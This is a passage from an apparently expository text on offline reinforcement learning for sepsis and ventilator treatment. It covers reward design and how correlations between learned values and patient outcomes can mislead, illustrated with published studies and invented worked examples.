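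With the strictest selection, the policy's estimated value was 66, compared with 35 for the best version of ordinary conservative Q-learning and 52 for the clinicians. The standard errors are around 20, so the lead over the clinicians could easily be chance. Weighted importance sampling, which produced these estimates, can also favor policies that stay close to what clinicians did, and stricter selection increased the overlap with the clinicians' choices. Selection hardly changed the gap in mortality between the lowest-valued and highest-valued quarters of the data, which was 24 to 25 percentage points with selection and 23 to 25 under conservative Q-learning without it.

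Pruning also requires judgment, because someone has to decide how to draw the random weights. In the simulators, Shirali and colleagues gave each intermediate reward ten times the average weight of survival, but found that this choice had little effect on the results. The more serious risk is permanently removing a good treatment. If the selection step removed the smaller breaths used in the ARDS Network trial because they led to worse early oxygen readings, the second program could never choose them, however strong the evidence that they improved survival.

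The method also suits only designers who use intermediate rewards as hints about survival, because the final policy gives no weight to kidney damage or days on a ventilator for their own sake.

### Choosing weights that the records can test

Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, start from the data instead. They argue that there is little point in choosing a reward if the records can't show whether the resulting policy is any good. They therefore accept a set of weights only if the policy trained on it passes two tests:

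- **Consistency:** under the same reward, its estimated value must be reasonably close to that of the clinicians' treatment. A large gap in either direction may mean that the designer forgot something important.
- **Evaluability:** a cautious lower limit for its value must not fall too far below the estimate itself, which would mean that the data are too thin.

If the designer's weights fail, an algorithm searches for the closest weights that pass. The researchers tried this on deciding when to take patients off a ventilator. Their reward penalizes more than 48 hours of ventilation, having to put a patient back on the ventilator, and abnormal vital signs off the ventilator. A designer who cared only about avoiding long ventilation would start with weights of 1, 0 and 0. The algorithm changed them to 0.82, 0.13 and 0.05, so the new reward also penalizes taking patients off too soon.

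This increased the effective sample size from 2.0 patients to 13.3, or from 80 to 96 when starting with equal weights. Both 13.3 and 96 are still small for a test set of 3,883 admissions, even though the researchers had shortened the records to about 20 steps to make evaluation easier.

Staying close to current practice also means keeping its faults. Prasad and colleagues note that clinicians tend to wait too long before taking patients off the ventilator. The accepted weights clustered around large penalties for unstable vital signs off the ventilator, which favor the same caution. If clinicians do wait too long, the tests will tend to reject the rewards that would correct the delay.

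The tests contain no medical knowledge, either. When the designer started with only the penalty for going back on the ventilator, the algorithm gave long ventilation a weight of −0.07. This negative weight turns the penalty for long ventilation into a small bonus, which no doctor would want. Because the data included only patients who left the hospital alive, the method could not check how any of these weights affected survival.

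Adjusting the weights also can't make up for heavy discounting. The ventilator program used γ = 0.9 with hourly steps, so at the first hour, a penalty that begins after 48 hours keeps only 0.6 percent of its size. The penalty for unstable vital signs applies as soon as a patient comes off the machine, so unless its weight is very small, it will influence early decisions far more.

### Learning the reward from discharge summaries

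Doctors weigh different outcomes when they describe a patient's stay, and the 2026 sepsis study tries to learn a reward from these descriptions. A language model reads each patient's discharge summary and rates the stay from 1 to 5. The two lowest ratings are for patients who died, 3 is for survival with severe lasting problems, and 5 is for a good recovery. The model also rates how much information each summary contains about sepsis treatment, and less informative summaries get less weight.

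A neural network then learns to give a reward for every four-hour step, based on the patient's condition and the doses of fluid and vasopressor. It trains on pairs of stays with different ratings. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of two stays, the model behind the training puts the probability that the first stay was better at

P = exp(R₁) ÷ [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

Training adjusts the network until the better-rated of two stays usually has the higher total reward, so nobody has to decide how many points to subtract for an hour of low blood pressure.

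The ratings seem sound. Three clinicians rated 150 of the summaries, and the language model's ratings agreed with theirs almost as closely as theirs agreed with one another (a weighted kappa of 0.910 compared with 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement). The learned reward follows recovery more closely than the survival-only reward does. Its correlation is 0.48 instead of 0.38 with days free of organ support, and 0.59 instead of 0.41 with the patient's destination after discharge. But its correlation with mortality is somewhat weaker, at −0.57 instead of −0.64. The pattern was similar in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

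A rating for the whole stay still doesn't show which decisions were good. The network has to divide the credit among the steps and may do so wrongly. Sicker patients receive more vasopressor and have worse stays, so the network could learn to penalize the drug itself. The learned reward does correlate with lower doses, and for patients with mild organ failure it falls as the doses rise. The researchers consider this pattern clinically plausible, and it may be, but confounding would produce it too.

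The rewards also change after the network has learned them. To keep training stable, the researchers clip extreme values and pass each step's reward through tanh, which limits it to between −1 and 1. This preserves the order of single steps but not necessarily of whole stays, because one very bad step can then lower a stay's total less than several mildly bad ones. The policy then learns with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, although the network compared undiscounted totals.

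Some hand-set weights remain. The instructions to the language model rank a patient who leaves for a hospice above one who dies in the hospital after a long illness, which some families would dispute. The training formula also gives a pair more influence the further apart its ratings are. It treats all one-point differences alike, so the step from 2 to 3, between death and survival with severe damage, counts only as much as the step from 4 to 5, between a partial recovery and a good one.

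## Measuring agreement between learned values and clinical goals

The sepsis study that learned a reward from discharge summaries evaluated its rewards by how closely their totals tracked survival and recovery. Yousuf and colleagues apply the same idea to learned values. They rank ventilation episodes by Q-value and check whether the ranking agrees with how safe the patients' readings were and how soon the episodes ended. A ranking leaves out a lot of information, but little else can be compared between values learned from different rewards.

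### Why raw values don't compare

Suppose one program, trained with a final reward of 100 points for survival and −100 for death, gives the current ventilator settings a value of 30. Another, trained with the hourly IntelliLung reward, gives them −5. The two numbers differ in at least three ways, so the lower value doesn't mean that the second program predicts a worse outcome for the patient.

The values learned by the two programs differ in their unit and zero point. With the mortality-only reward, one point is half a percent of the gap between survival and death. With the IntelliLung reward, one point is the difference between an hour with every reading in range and an hour with none in range. Without the term for ventilator-free days (VFD), the best possible hour in the IntelliLung reward scores 0, so a patient who is doing well can have a slightly negative value.

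The horizon also affects learned values. Discounting makes each value depend on the time left in the episode, and programs use different discount factors and step lengths.

Using ranks removes the first two differences. Multiplying all of a program's values by ten, adding 50 to each or taking their exponentials doesn't change the order of the patients. Neither does any other increasing transformation, meaning one that always gives the larger of two numbers the larger result.

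The transformation has to apply to the values, though. Adding a constant to the hourly reward instead moves patients with long stays up the ranking, because the constant is added every hour. One extra point per hour raises the value by 62 points if 97 hours remain and by 21 points if 24 hours remain.

Potential-based shaping can also change the ranking of patients. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) examines this problem for a related measure, the correlation between the total rewards that two reward functions give to the same episodes. Shaping leaves this correlation unchanged if all episodes start in the same state and end in the same state. But patients in intensive care start in very different states, so adding the same increasingly large potential to two unrelated rewards can push the correlation toward 1, even though the rewards still favor different treatments.

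A rank comparison therefore tests what the values reveal about patients. It doesn't test which treatments the program would choose.

### Spearman's correlation on six episodes

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is *Spearman's correlation*, ρ. With n episodes, and dᵢ for the difference between the two ranks of episode i, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

The result ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. The formula assumes that no two episodes tie. If some do, each tied episode gets the average of the ranks that its group would occupy, and ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two columns of ranks.

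To check a program's values against the goals of ventilation, one can proceed as follows:

1. Take episodes from patients the program didn't train on.
2. For each hour, look up the Q-value of the settings the staff actually chose.
3. Average these Q-values over the episode.
4. From the records, calculate the episode's mean range reward and its length in hours.
5. Rank the episodes by each of the three numbers, and correlate the value ranks with the other two.

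Values that follow the goals should correlate positively with the range reward and negatively with length.

Yousuf and colleagues report correlations between episode averages, but their preprint doesn't state whether the episodes came only from the test set, or whether the Q-values are for the recorded settings or the ones the policy would choose. Q-values for the recorded settings make more sense here, because the recorded readings resulted from those settings.

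Using the Q-value from the first hour, instead of averaging over the episode, would show the program's estimate before the settings had much effect. The average includes later hours, when the patient's state already reflects the response to treatment, so it will probably agree more closely with the range reward than the first-hour value would.

Here are six invented episodes with values from two programs, one trained on VFD and safe ranges and the other on survival alone:

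| Episode | Mean range reward | Hours | Mean value (VFD and ranges) | Mean value (survival) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 40 | −0.8 | 52 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 30 | −3.0 | 71 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 60 | −2.1 | 47 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 90 | −5.5 | 58 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 150 | −6.4 | 20 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 200 | −14.0 | −12 |

Replacing each number with its rank in the column, from 1 for the lowest to 6 for the highest, gives

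| Episode | Range reward | Hours | VFD and ranges | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

For the program trained on VFD and ranges, the value ranks differ from the range-reward ranks by 0, 2, 0, 0, −2 and 0. The squares add up to 8, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × 8 ÷ (6 × 35) = 0.77

For the survival program, the differences are −2, 4, −2, 2, −2 and 0. Their squares add up to 32, so ρ is only 0.09. It is low mainly because episode 2 has the highest survival value even though its readings were often out of range.

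For length of stay, the squared rank differences add up to 64 for both programs, so both have a ρ of −0.83. Both programs' values follow length of stay equally well, but only one program's values follow the readings.

The example also shows that ranks leave out how far apart the values are. If the first program had assigned episode 6 a value of −140 instead of −14, every rank would be the same, and so would both of its Spearman correlations. *Pearson's correlation*, the ordinary kind, measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so this one change would weaken the program's correlation with length from −0.93 to −0.79.

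Six episodes are far too few to test whether the rankings agree. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation of 0.77 or stronger, in either direction, would still occur about one time in ten.

### The IntelliLung result

The real comparison uses the 12,572 patients pooled from three databases. Yousuf and colleagues used 80 percent of the data for training and 20 percent for testing. They balanced the two sets for episode length and mortality and kept each patient's episodes in the same set.

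The program was a *factored* version of conservative Q-learning. An ordinary network would need a separate output for each of the 1,870 combinations of ventilator settings in the records. The factored network scores each range of each setting, such as 40 to 60 percent oxygen, and values a combination by adding the scores for its six settings. Evidence about a common oxygen range therefore also informs the values of rare combinations that include it. A sum can't represent interactions between settings, though, such as a breath volume that is safe only at a low breathing rate.

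The team trained this program on three rewards. One was the IntelliLung reward, with the VFD term paid every hour. Another was a final reward of 100 points for survival or −100 for death, and the third added the hourly range reward to that final reward. The correlations in the table are theirs, while the 95 percent intervals are estimates calculated here from the approximate number of test episodes:

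| Reward used in training | ρ with range reward | Estimated interval | ρ with episode length | Estimated interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFD and safe ranges | 0.37 | 0.34 to 0.40 | −0.33 | −0.36 to −0.29 |
| Mortality | −0.04 | −0.08 to 0.00 | −0.31 | −0.35 to −0.27 |
| Mortality and safe ranges | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.36 to −0.29 |

Yousuf and colleagues conclude that a program trained on the mortality rewards ignores the safe ranges, even when its training includes the range reward. In their view, the new reward helps the Q-values "more effectively capture performance across both medical objectives", which are less time on the ventilator and safe readings.

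The table supports this for the readings, but for time on the ventilator, which the team calls its primary objective, the three rewards perform almost identically. Even the values trained on mortality alone, with no reward for a short stay, correlate with length at −0.31, though discounting alone could produce such a correlation. The similar length correlations make it less likely that the new reward's values followed the readings only because short stays tend to have better readings. If that were the reason, the other two sets of values should have followed the readings about as well.

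A correlation of 0.37 is also far from close agreement. If the values and the range rewards have a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, then for two episodes picked at random, the one with the better readings has the higher value about 63 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and the program trained on mortality and safe ranges is right about 51 percent of the time.

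### How precise the numbers are

Yousuf and colleagues give no margins of error. The three databases contain 12,951 episodes, so a fifth of them comes to about 2,590. For a correlation near zero, the standard error is roughly

1 ÷ √(n − 3) = 1 ÷ √2,587 ≈ 0.02

A 95 percent margin is about twice that, or 0.04. It is slightly smaller for stronger correlations, so the interval around 0.37 runs from 0.34 to 0.40. If the team used all the episodes instead of the test set, the margin would be just under 0.02.

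The new reward leads the others by at least 0.33 in the range column, many times the margin. The largest difference in the length column is 0.02, which may be partly rounding and would be too small to matter clinically even if real.

A rigorous test of such differences would have to account for the fact that all three programs valued the same episodes. If two sets of values mostly rise and fall together, the chance selection of test patients affects both correlations in much the same way, so the difference between them can be estimated more precisely than either one alone. A *bootstrap* would account for this by drawing patients at random with replacement, recalculating both correlations and their difference, and repeating the process a thousand times or more.

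A margin of error for sampling doesn't cover variation between training runs. Two programs trained on the same data with the same reward can learn different values, because training starts from random network weights and draws the data in random order. Yousuf and colleagues trained five policies for each reward weight when they studied VFD as a final reward, but the comparison with mortality has only one number per reward and no measure of spread.

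In another ventilation study, *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment*, Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2024) trained a conservative Q-learning program five times and correlated its values with death. The correlations had a standard deviation of 0.035 across runs. If the IntelliLung programs varied as much, two single runs with the same reward could easily differ by up to 0.1. The new reward's lead over the range reward is larger than that, at 0.33 or more, but the two mortality rewards differ by only 0.08, so the table can't show whether adding the range reward to the mortality reward had a small effect or none.

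The comparison also depends on the size of the mortality reward. The team tried several weights for VFD but reports only one mortality reward, ±100, which is large enough to far outweigh the range reward. With a smaller mortality reward, the readings might have influenced the learned values more.

A machine-written summary of Yousuf and colleagues' 2026 version gives new figures, which are less certain than the preprint's because they are secondhand. According to the summary, the team now correlates the values with VFD instead of episode length, and the reward chosen by multi-objective optimization reaches a correlation of 0.56. Mortality rewards correlated strongly with VFD only at a weight of 100, where the correlation with the range reward fell to 0.13. If this is right, a smaller mortality reward would not have met both goals either. The summary also describes a different training setup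 and a different VFD rule, under which patients who die score 0. These differences may explain why the mortality reward's correlation with the readings is 0.13 there and 0.04 in the preprint.

### Correlating values with death

Other studies compare the learned values with whether patients died, the natural check for a program meant to improve survival. Eghbali and colleagues did this for ConformalDQN, a program that chooses three ventilator settings every four hours. They used 29,270 patients from MIMIC-IV and kept 5,854 for testing.

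They took their reward from Kondrup and colleagues, but their version of the formula subtracts the later severity score from the earlier one, so it rewards improvement. This is further evidence that the opposite sign in the DeepVent formula is a misprint.

ConformalDQN is designed to avoid treatments that clinicians would rarely choose. It estimates how likely clinicians are to choose each of 343 combinations of settings, and uses data from a separate group of 2,927 patients to set a minimum probability. It then picks the combination with the highest Q-value among those that meet this minimum.

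For every test patient, Eghbali and colleagues took the Q-value of the first recorded action and calculated its Pearson correlation with death, scored as 1 for patients who died and 0 for the others:

| Program | Correlation with death (mean ± standard deviation, five runs) |
|---|---|
| ConformalDQN | −0.563 ± 0.003 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −0.429 ± 0.035 |
| Deep Q-network without safeguards | −0.410 ± 0.011 |

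All three programs were meant to learn from the same kind of reward, so this comparison is between algorithms. Yousuf and colleagues instead kept the algorithm fixed and compared rewards.

ConformalDQN's stronger correlation must come from its training, which also includes learning to predict what clinicians would do. Its filter for unusual treatments can't directly explain the correlation, because the filter affects which action the program chooses but not the Q-value of an action already in the records.

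The standard deviations measure only the variation between training runs. With 5,854 test patients, sampling adds a margin of error of about 0.02, which is much smaller than ConformalDQN's lead of 0.13.

When one of the two variables is yes or no, Pearson's correlation equals the gap between the two groups' average values, in standard deviations, multiplied by √[p(1 − p)], where p is the share of patients who died. Eghbali and colleagues estimate survival under the physicians at 74.9 percent, so p is probably about 0.25 and the square root about 0.43. By this formula, ConformalDQN's values were about 1.3 standard deviations lower on average for patients who died than for survivors. For conservative Q-learning, the gap was about 1.0.

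The formula also shows why correlations with death from different hospitals or studies aren't directly comparable. The same gap of 1.0 standard deviations gives a correlation of −0.43 if 25 percent of patients die and −0.30 if 10 percent die. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of −0.49 for its ventilation program, but that correlation is with *estimated* mortality, so it isn't directly comparable either.

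Spearman's correlation has a similar limit, because a yes-or-no outcome produces many ties. Even if every survivor had a higher value than every patient who died, ρ would reach only −0.75 with 25 percent deaths and −0.52 with 10 percent. The *area under the ROC curve* is a better measure of how well the values rank survivors above patients who died. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher value than a randomly chosen patient who died, and it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, whatever the death rate.

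### Plotting mortality against value

Sepsis researchers have often plotted the relationship between learned values and mortality as a curve instead of reducing it to a single correlation. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) describes an early version. The researchers learned Q-values for the physicians' own policy with SARSA, a method that updates each value using the action the physicians took next, not the best available one. They then sorted the test-set Q-values into bins and calculated each bin's mortality as the share of its Q-values that came from patients who died. Mortality fell as Q-values rose.

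Liu and colleagues found that mortality declined steadily across 20 bins, and they shaded a 95 percent confidence band around the decline. If every time step has its own label, a patient with 18 steps counts 18 times, always with the same outcome. A band that treats those steps as separate patients could be up to four times too narrow. Bootstrap resampling of whole patients avoids this.

The curve can also translate values into survival rates. Eghbali and colleagues learned new values by fitted Q-evaluation, with a reward for survival alone. They then grouped the physicians' Q-values into bins, calculated 90-day survival in each and looked up the survival rate that matched each policy's average value. The last column adds the survival rate that the value itself implies, which is (V + 1) ÷ 2 for a reward of ±1 without discounting:

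| Policy | Average value | Survival read from the curve | Survival implied by the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.491 | 74.9% | 74.6% |
| DeepVent | 0.581 | 81.7% | 79.1% |
| ConformalDQN | 0.639 | 83.9% | 82.0% |

The two figures almost match for the physicians, but the curve gives survival rates for the learned policies that are two to three points higher than their values imply. Both columns are valid only if the evaluation method estimated the learned policies' values correctly. The curve also requires a value of 0.639 to correspond to the same survival rate under ConformalDQN as it did for the physicians' patients.

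Comparing a predicted probability with the observed rate in this way is called checking *calibration*. Neither Pearson's nor Spearman's correlation can do this, because both would stay the same if a program overestimated every patient's value by 0.5. Nanayakkara found that patients in their last 24 hours still had a median value above 0.75. A correlation can miss this kind of error because those patients may still rank below everyone else.

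### Which measure fits which comparison

Spearman's correlation is the sensible choice for rewards with different units, such as the three in the IntelliLung table. A small change in value near the top of one program's scale may correspond to a large change in another's, and the clinical goals don't require a linear relationship. Episode lengths are also very uneven, and a few stays of hundreds of hours could dominate Pearson's correlation.

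Pearson's correlation is useful when the distances between values matter, as they do when comparing two rewards directly. A program chooses treatments by their average return, which depends on those distances. Suppose treatment A always leads to a return of 5, while treatment B leads to 0 or 9 with equal probability. The averages are 5 and 4.5, so A is better. If a second reward squared every return, the averages would be 25 and 40.5, so B would be better. The three possible outcomes are in the same order under both rewards, so Spearman's correlation between them is 1. Pearson's is 0.96, which is high but still shows that the two rewards aren't equivalent.

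*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* uses Pearson's correlation because two rewards have the same best policies if the returns under one are a positive multiple of the returns under the other, plus a constant. Other increasing transformations of the returns may change which policies are best.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) also uses rankings, but it ranks episodes or distributions of episodes. Its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares a person's order of preference with the order a reward implies. In the example, a doctor would compare the certain result of A with the gamble of B, and the squared reward would fail if the doctor preferred A. Rescaling a reward doesn't change the coefficient, and neither does potential-based shaping if the distributions share the same mix of starting states. For ventilation, doctors would have to compare the likely results of two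 treatment strategies for the same kind of patient, which takes much more work than calculating a correlation from records.

A calibration curve is the best check on values learned from survival alone, because each value implies a probability that can be compared with the survival rate in the records. The curve should account for discounting and the time left. Values learned from the IntelliLung reward can't be calibrated this way, since no survival rate corresponds to a value of −5, for example. But one can still divide the episodes into 20 groups by value and plot each group's average range reward and average length. The published correlation of 0.37 could come from readings that improve a little from each group to the next. It could also come mostly from the lowest groups, if the program gives low values to the patients with the worst readings but orders the rest almost at random. The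 second pattern would be much less useful to a doctor choosing settings for a typical patient.

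## What a correlation with learned values can hide

In the IntelliLung comparison, values trained on safe ranges and ventilator-free days (VFD) had a correlation of 0.37 with the range reward, while values trained on mortality had almost none. The reward itself, the length of the stay, early deaths and the severity of the illness all affect a correlation like this, so it can be high or low for reasons unrelated to good treatment.

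### A reward that predicts itself

A program trained on the range reward learns to predict future range reward, so its values should correlate with that reward whether or not the ranges are good for patients.

Suppose a designer gave one point per hour to every patient taller than 170 centimeters. Height is part of the state in the IntelliLung data, so the program would soon learn that tall patients earn points. With 97 hours left and γ = 0.99, a tall patient would have a value of 62 and a short one 0. If all stays were equally long, the correlation between value and reward would be 1, even though the program had learned nothing about ventilation.

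The range reward is more sensible than that, but it is almost as easy to predict. All seven of its measurements are in the state, and Yousuf and colleagues carry old readings forward until new ones arrive, which leaves many of them unchanged from one hour to the next. A program can predict the next few hours' reward from the current readings without learning how the ventilator settings affect them.

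For one purpose, this circularity does no harm. The correlation can still show whether a large final reward drowns out the range reward.

Yousuf and colleagues also conclude that their reward is better suited than mortality to the goal of reducing lung injury from the ventilator. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because none of the seven measurements records the pressure or volume of the breaths. A patient could have perfect readings while the ventilator overstretched the lungs, as could happen with the larger breaths in the ARDS Network trial.

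A better test would use safety measures that are not in the reward. When staff set either the volume or the pressure of each breath, the other depends on the patient's lungs. The IntelliLung state already includes airway pressure and observed breath volume, so the team could check whether higher learned values go with gentler ventilation. Other measurements would add little. Base excess, for example, is calculated from blood pH and carbon dioxide, which are both in the range reward.

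Xu and colleagues took a step in this direction with medR. Their reward has no term for death, so they could plot mortality against the total reward of each recorded stay as an outside check. To keep the comparison fair, they left out competing rewards that include mortality.

But deaths still influenced the design. A language model chose the measurements for the reward partly by their correlation with death. The team then chose among candidate rewards partly by how closely their totals followed a score for survival and stable SOFA. The chosen rewards reach correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 with that score, but some of this agreement comes from the selection. The score is also flawed because, as printed, it gives no credit for hours in which a patient's SOFA has improved well beyond its starting level. A cleaner test would use at least one outcome that played no part in any stage of the design.

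### How discounting ties value to length

Values can correlate with the length of a stay even if the reward has nothing to do with time. Suppose the only reward is 100 points for survival or −100 for death, and a program predicts both the outcome and the length of each stay perfectly. With γ = 0.99 and hourly steps, a survivor's average value over a stay of n hours is

average value = 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) ÷ (0.01 × n)

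For a patient who dies, it is the same number with a minus sign:

| Hours | Average value, survivor | Average value, patient who dies |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 89 | −89 |
| 97 | 64 | −64 |
| 240 | 38 | −38 |
| 504 | 20 | −20 |

Longer stays have lower values among survivors but *higher* values among patients who die.

Most patients survive, so the overall correlation between value and length of stay is negative. If 80 percent survive and lengths of stay are distributed the same way in both groups, then ranking patients from highest value to lowest puts the survivors first, from shortest stay to longest, and then the patients who died, from longest stay to shortest. In a large sample, Spearman's correlation then equals the share who died minus the share who survived, or 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

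Real programs predict outcomes and lengths much less accurately, which weakens the correlation. Discounting alone could easily produce the −0.31 that Yousuf and colleagues found for the mortality reward, so the −0.33 for their own reward is poor evidence that its terms for time on the ventilator had any effect.

Gottesman and colleagues used the same relationship to interpret their sepsis values. With γ = 0.95, an average of 13 steps and a mortality of 21 percent, the physicians' policy should be worth about 0.95¹³ × (79 − 21), or 30 points, which matched their estimate. One model estimated the learned policy's value at 70. Even with no deaths, 13 steps would give only about 51, so the model must also have predicted stays roughly half as long.

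Removing discounting would end a mortality reward's built-in link to length of stay, but it would make offline estimates less stable. It is more practical to compare stays of similar length, separately for survivors and for patients who died. As stays lengthen from 90 to 100 hours, discounting lowers a perfectly predicted survivor's average value only from 66 to 63, so larger differences must have another cause. But if good settings shorten stays, matching on length also removes part of their benefit, so researchers should also report the unmatched result.

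Length could also affect the correlation with the range reward, if short stays have both higher values and better readings. A *partial correlation* adjusts for this. With V for value, R for range reward and L for length, it is

ρ(V, R given L) = [ρ(V, R) − ρ(V, L) × ρ(R, L)] ÷ √{[1 − ρ(V, L)²] × [1 − ρ(R, L)²]}

Yousuf and colleagues report the first two correlations, 0.37 and −0.33, but not the one between readings and length. If it were −0.4, the adjusted correlation would be 0.28. Length can explain some of the 0.37, but not all of it. The adjusted correlation would be zero only if the product of the two correlations with length were 0.37, and even a perfect correlation of −1 between readings and length would give a product of only 0.33.

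### When death ends the episode

Death also shortens episodes, so a negative correlation with length isn't always a good sign. In this invented example, program A gives the highest values to quick recoveries and the lowest to early deaths. Program B simply gives higher values to shorter episodes:

| Patient | Hours on the ventilator | Outcome | Value rank, program A | Value rank, program B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
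| 1 | 10 | Died | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | Died | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 30 | Survived | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 60 | Survived | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 120 | Survived | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 200 | Survived | 3 | 1 |

Rank 6 is the highest value. Program B's correlation with length is −1, a perfect result by the IntelliLung standard, although it gives the two patients who died higher values than everyone else. Program A's correlation is 0.43, which has the wrong sign.

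Statisticians call death a *competing event* here, because a patient who dies on the ventilator can no longer come off it alive. *Hospitalization and survival of solid organ transplant recipients with coronavirus disease 2019* handles the same problem by using days alive and out of hospital instead of length of stay.

VFD does the same for ventilation. As *Design aspects of COVID-19 treatment trials* explains, patients who die on the ventilator are counted as if they had needed it for the whole period. If patients 1 and 2 are both assigned the longest duration for this reason, program A's correlation with duration becomes −0.99 and program B's becomes 0.41, so the better program now gets the better result.

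A combined measure can still hide opposite effects on mortality and duration, so it helps to look at each separately as well. Serpa and colleagues tested a way to do this for trials. The analysis stops if more patients die in the treatment group, and otherwise compares the survivors.

In a simulation of a treatment that saved lives but prolonged ventilation, this method found a difference in 79 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for a t-test on ventilator-free days. When the treatment only saved lives, the method found a difference among survivors in 5 percent of trials, the rate expected by chance. The method is therefore useful only alongside the mortality result.

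The same approach would work for learned values. Researchers could compare mortality between the higher-valued and lower-valued halves of the episodes, then compare time on the ventilator among survivors. The second comparison could mislead if many patients in one half died, because the survivors in that half may be unusually robust.

### Ranking patients instead of treatments

Doctors need to know which treatment is better for a particular patient. A correlation with learned values across patients mostly reflects how ill different people are, so it can be in the expected direction even when the values rank the worse treatment higher for that patient.

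Ji and colleagues illustrate the problem with healthy and sick patients, where doctors treat the sick ones aggressively. Here is a version with invented numbers:

| Patients | Treatment | Number | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less ill | None | 700 | 35 (5%) |
| Less ill | Aggressive | 100 | 4 (4%) |
| Very ill | None | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Very ill | Aggressive | 180 | 72 (40%) |

Aggressive treatment lowers mortality in both severity groups. But 27 percent of all treated patients died, compared with 6.5 percent of untreated patients, because doctors mostly treated the very ill. A program whose state left out severity would assign a higher value to withholding treatment than to aggressive treatment.

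These values would have a correlation of −0.28 with death, so patients with higher values died less often. But if doctors followed the program and treated nobody, 160 of the 1,000 patients would die instead of 123.

Something similar can happen when the reward itself measures severity. Riachi and colleagues discuss a program by Cheng and colleagues that chooses when to order blood tests and is penalized when SOFA rises. A blood test doesn't directly change SOFA, but doctors may test very ill patients more often, and those patients' scores may stay high. The program can therefore learn to treat frequent testing as harmful.

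Adding severity to the state helps, but it doesn't make the correlation a good test of treatment choices. Suppose ten patients have five levels of severity, with two patients at each level. One receives setting A and the other setting B:

| Severity | Readings in range, A | Readings in range, B | Learned value, A | Learned value, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 95% | 91% | 86 | 90 |
| 2 | 87% | 83% | 78 | 82 |
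| 3 | 79% | 75% | 70 | 74 |
| 4 | 71% | 67% | 62 | 66 |
| 5 | 63% | 59% | 54 | 58 |

Setting A gives better readings than B at every severity level, but the program always assigns B the higher value. The correlation between its values and the readings is still 0.94. A program that predicted only from severity would reach 0.98, and one that got every choice right would reach 1. The correlations for a program that is always wrong about treatment and one that is always right therefore differ by only 0.06.

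Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, provide a way to separate the two questions. A cluster can be any group of related observations, such as patients with the same severity. If Bₓ and Bᵧ are the shares of the variation in ranks that lie between clusters, the overall correlation is approximately

ρ ≈ ρ(between) × √(BₓBᵧ) + ρ(within) × √[(1 − Bₓ)(1 − Bᵧ)]

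In the example, the correlation is 1 between severity levels and −1 within them. About 97 percent of the variation in ranks is between levels, so the overall correlation is 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94. Reporting the within-level correlation would reveal the program's mistake.

Tu and colleagues show that the within-cluster correlation equals the partial Spearman correlation adjusted for cluster. For ventilation, the clusters could be groups of patients with similar SOFA scores and oxygen problems. Researchers should measure both at the start of ventilation, because later measurements partly reflect the treatment.

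Severity would have to correlate at about −0.61 with both the values and the readings to account for the whole 0.37 correlation in the IntelliLung result. General risk of death is an unlikely explanation, because values trained on mortality should reflect it too, and their correlation with the range reward was only −0.04. The severity of the lung failure is more plausible, since oxygen readings make up half of the range reward.

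Adjustment can correct only for what the records contain. A doctor may notice that a patient is struggling to breathe and change the ventilator settings before any measurement shows it. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows that even a small amount of such unrecorded information can heavily bias estimates of a policy's value if it affects every decision.

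For example, suppose hidden information makes the estimated probability of each recorded action wrong by 5 percent, always in the same direction. Over 97 hourly steps, the patient's weight in an importance sampling estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.05⁹⁷, or about 114. If it affected only one decision, the error would be 5 percent. Namkoong and colleagues propose a method for calculating how large the bias could be when hidden information mostly affects a single decision.

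Researchers can also compare two actions in the same state, which removes differences between patients from the values. Roggeveen and colleagues use this difference, called delta-Q, to compare a policy's choices with those of physicians. In the example with five levels, the learned value of B is four points higher than that of A at every level, but the readings are four percentage points worse under B. The difference in values is a prediction, so researchers still have to compare it with what happened to similar patients who received each treatment.

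A program whose values correlate more strongly with mortality can still choose worse treatments. In *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, DeepVent's values correlated more strongly with estimated mortality than those of a program restricted to treatments like those in the records (−0.38 compared with −0.30). But DeepVent met safety limits less often in simulated patients (35 percent compared with 42 percent).

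### Values for treatments that patients did not receive

Comparing learned values with recorded outcomes can test only the values of treatments that clinicians gave, and a learned policy may recommend others. In Ji and colleagues' reconstruction of the AI Clinician, the state of the woman recovering from heart surgery occurs 632 times in the training data, and clinicians chose the recommended dose six of those times. Even if the learned value of that dose were very wrong, the error would directly affect fewer than 1 percent of the values compared with outcomes for that state. But a doctor who followed the policy would give the dose every time. The same reconstruction has 15 states in which clinicians chose the recommended action in at most 1 percent of cases.

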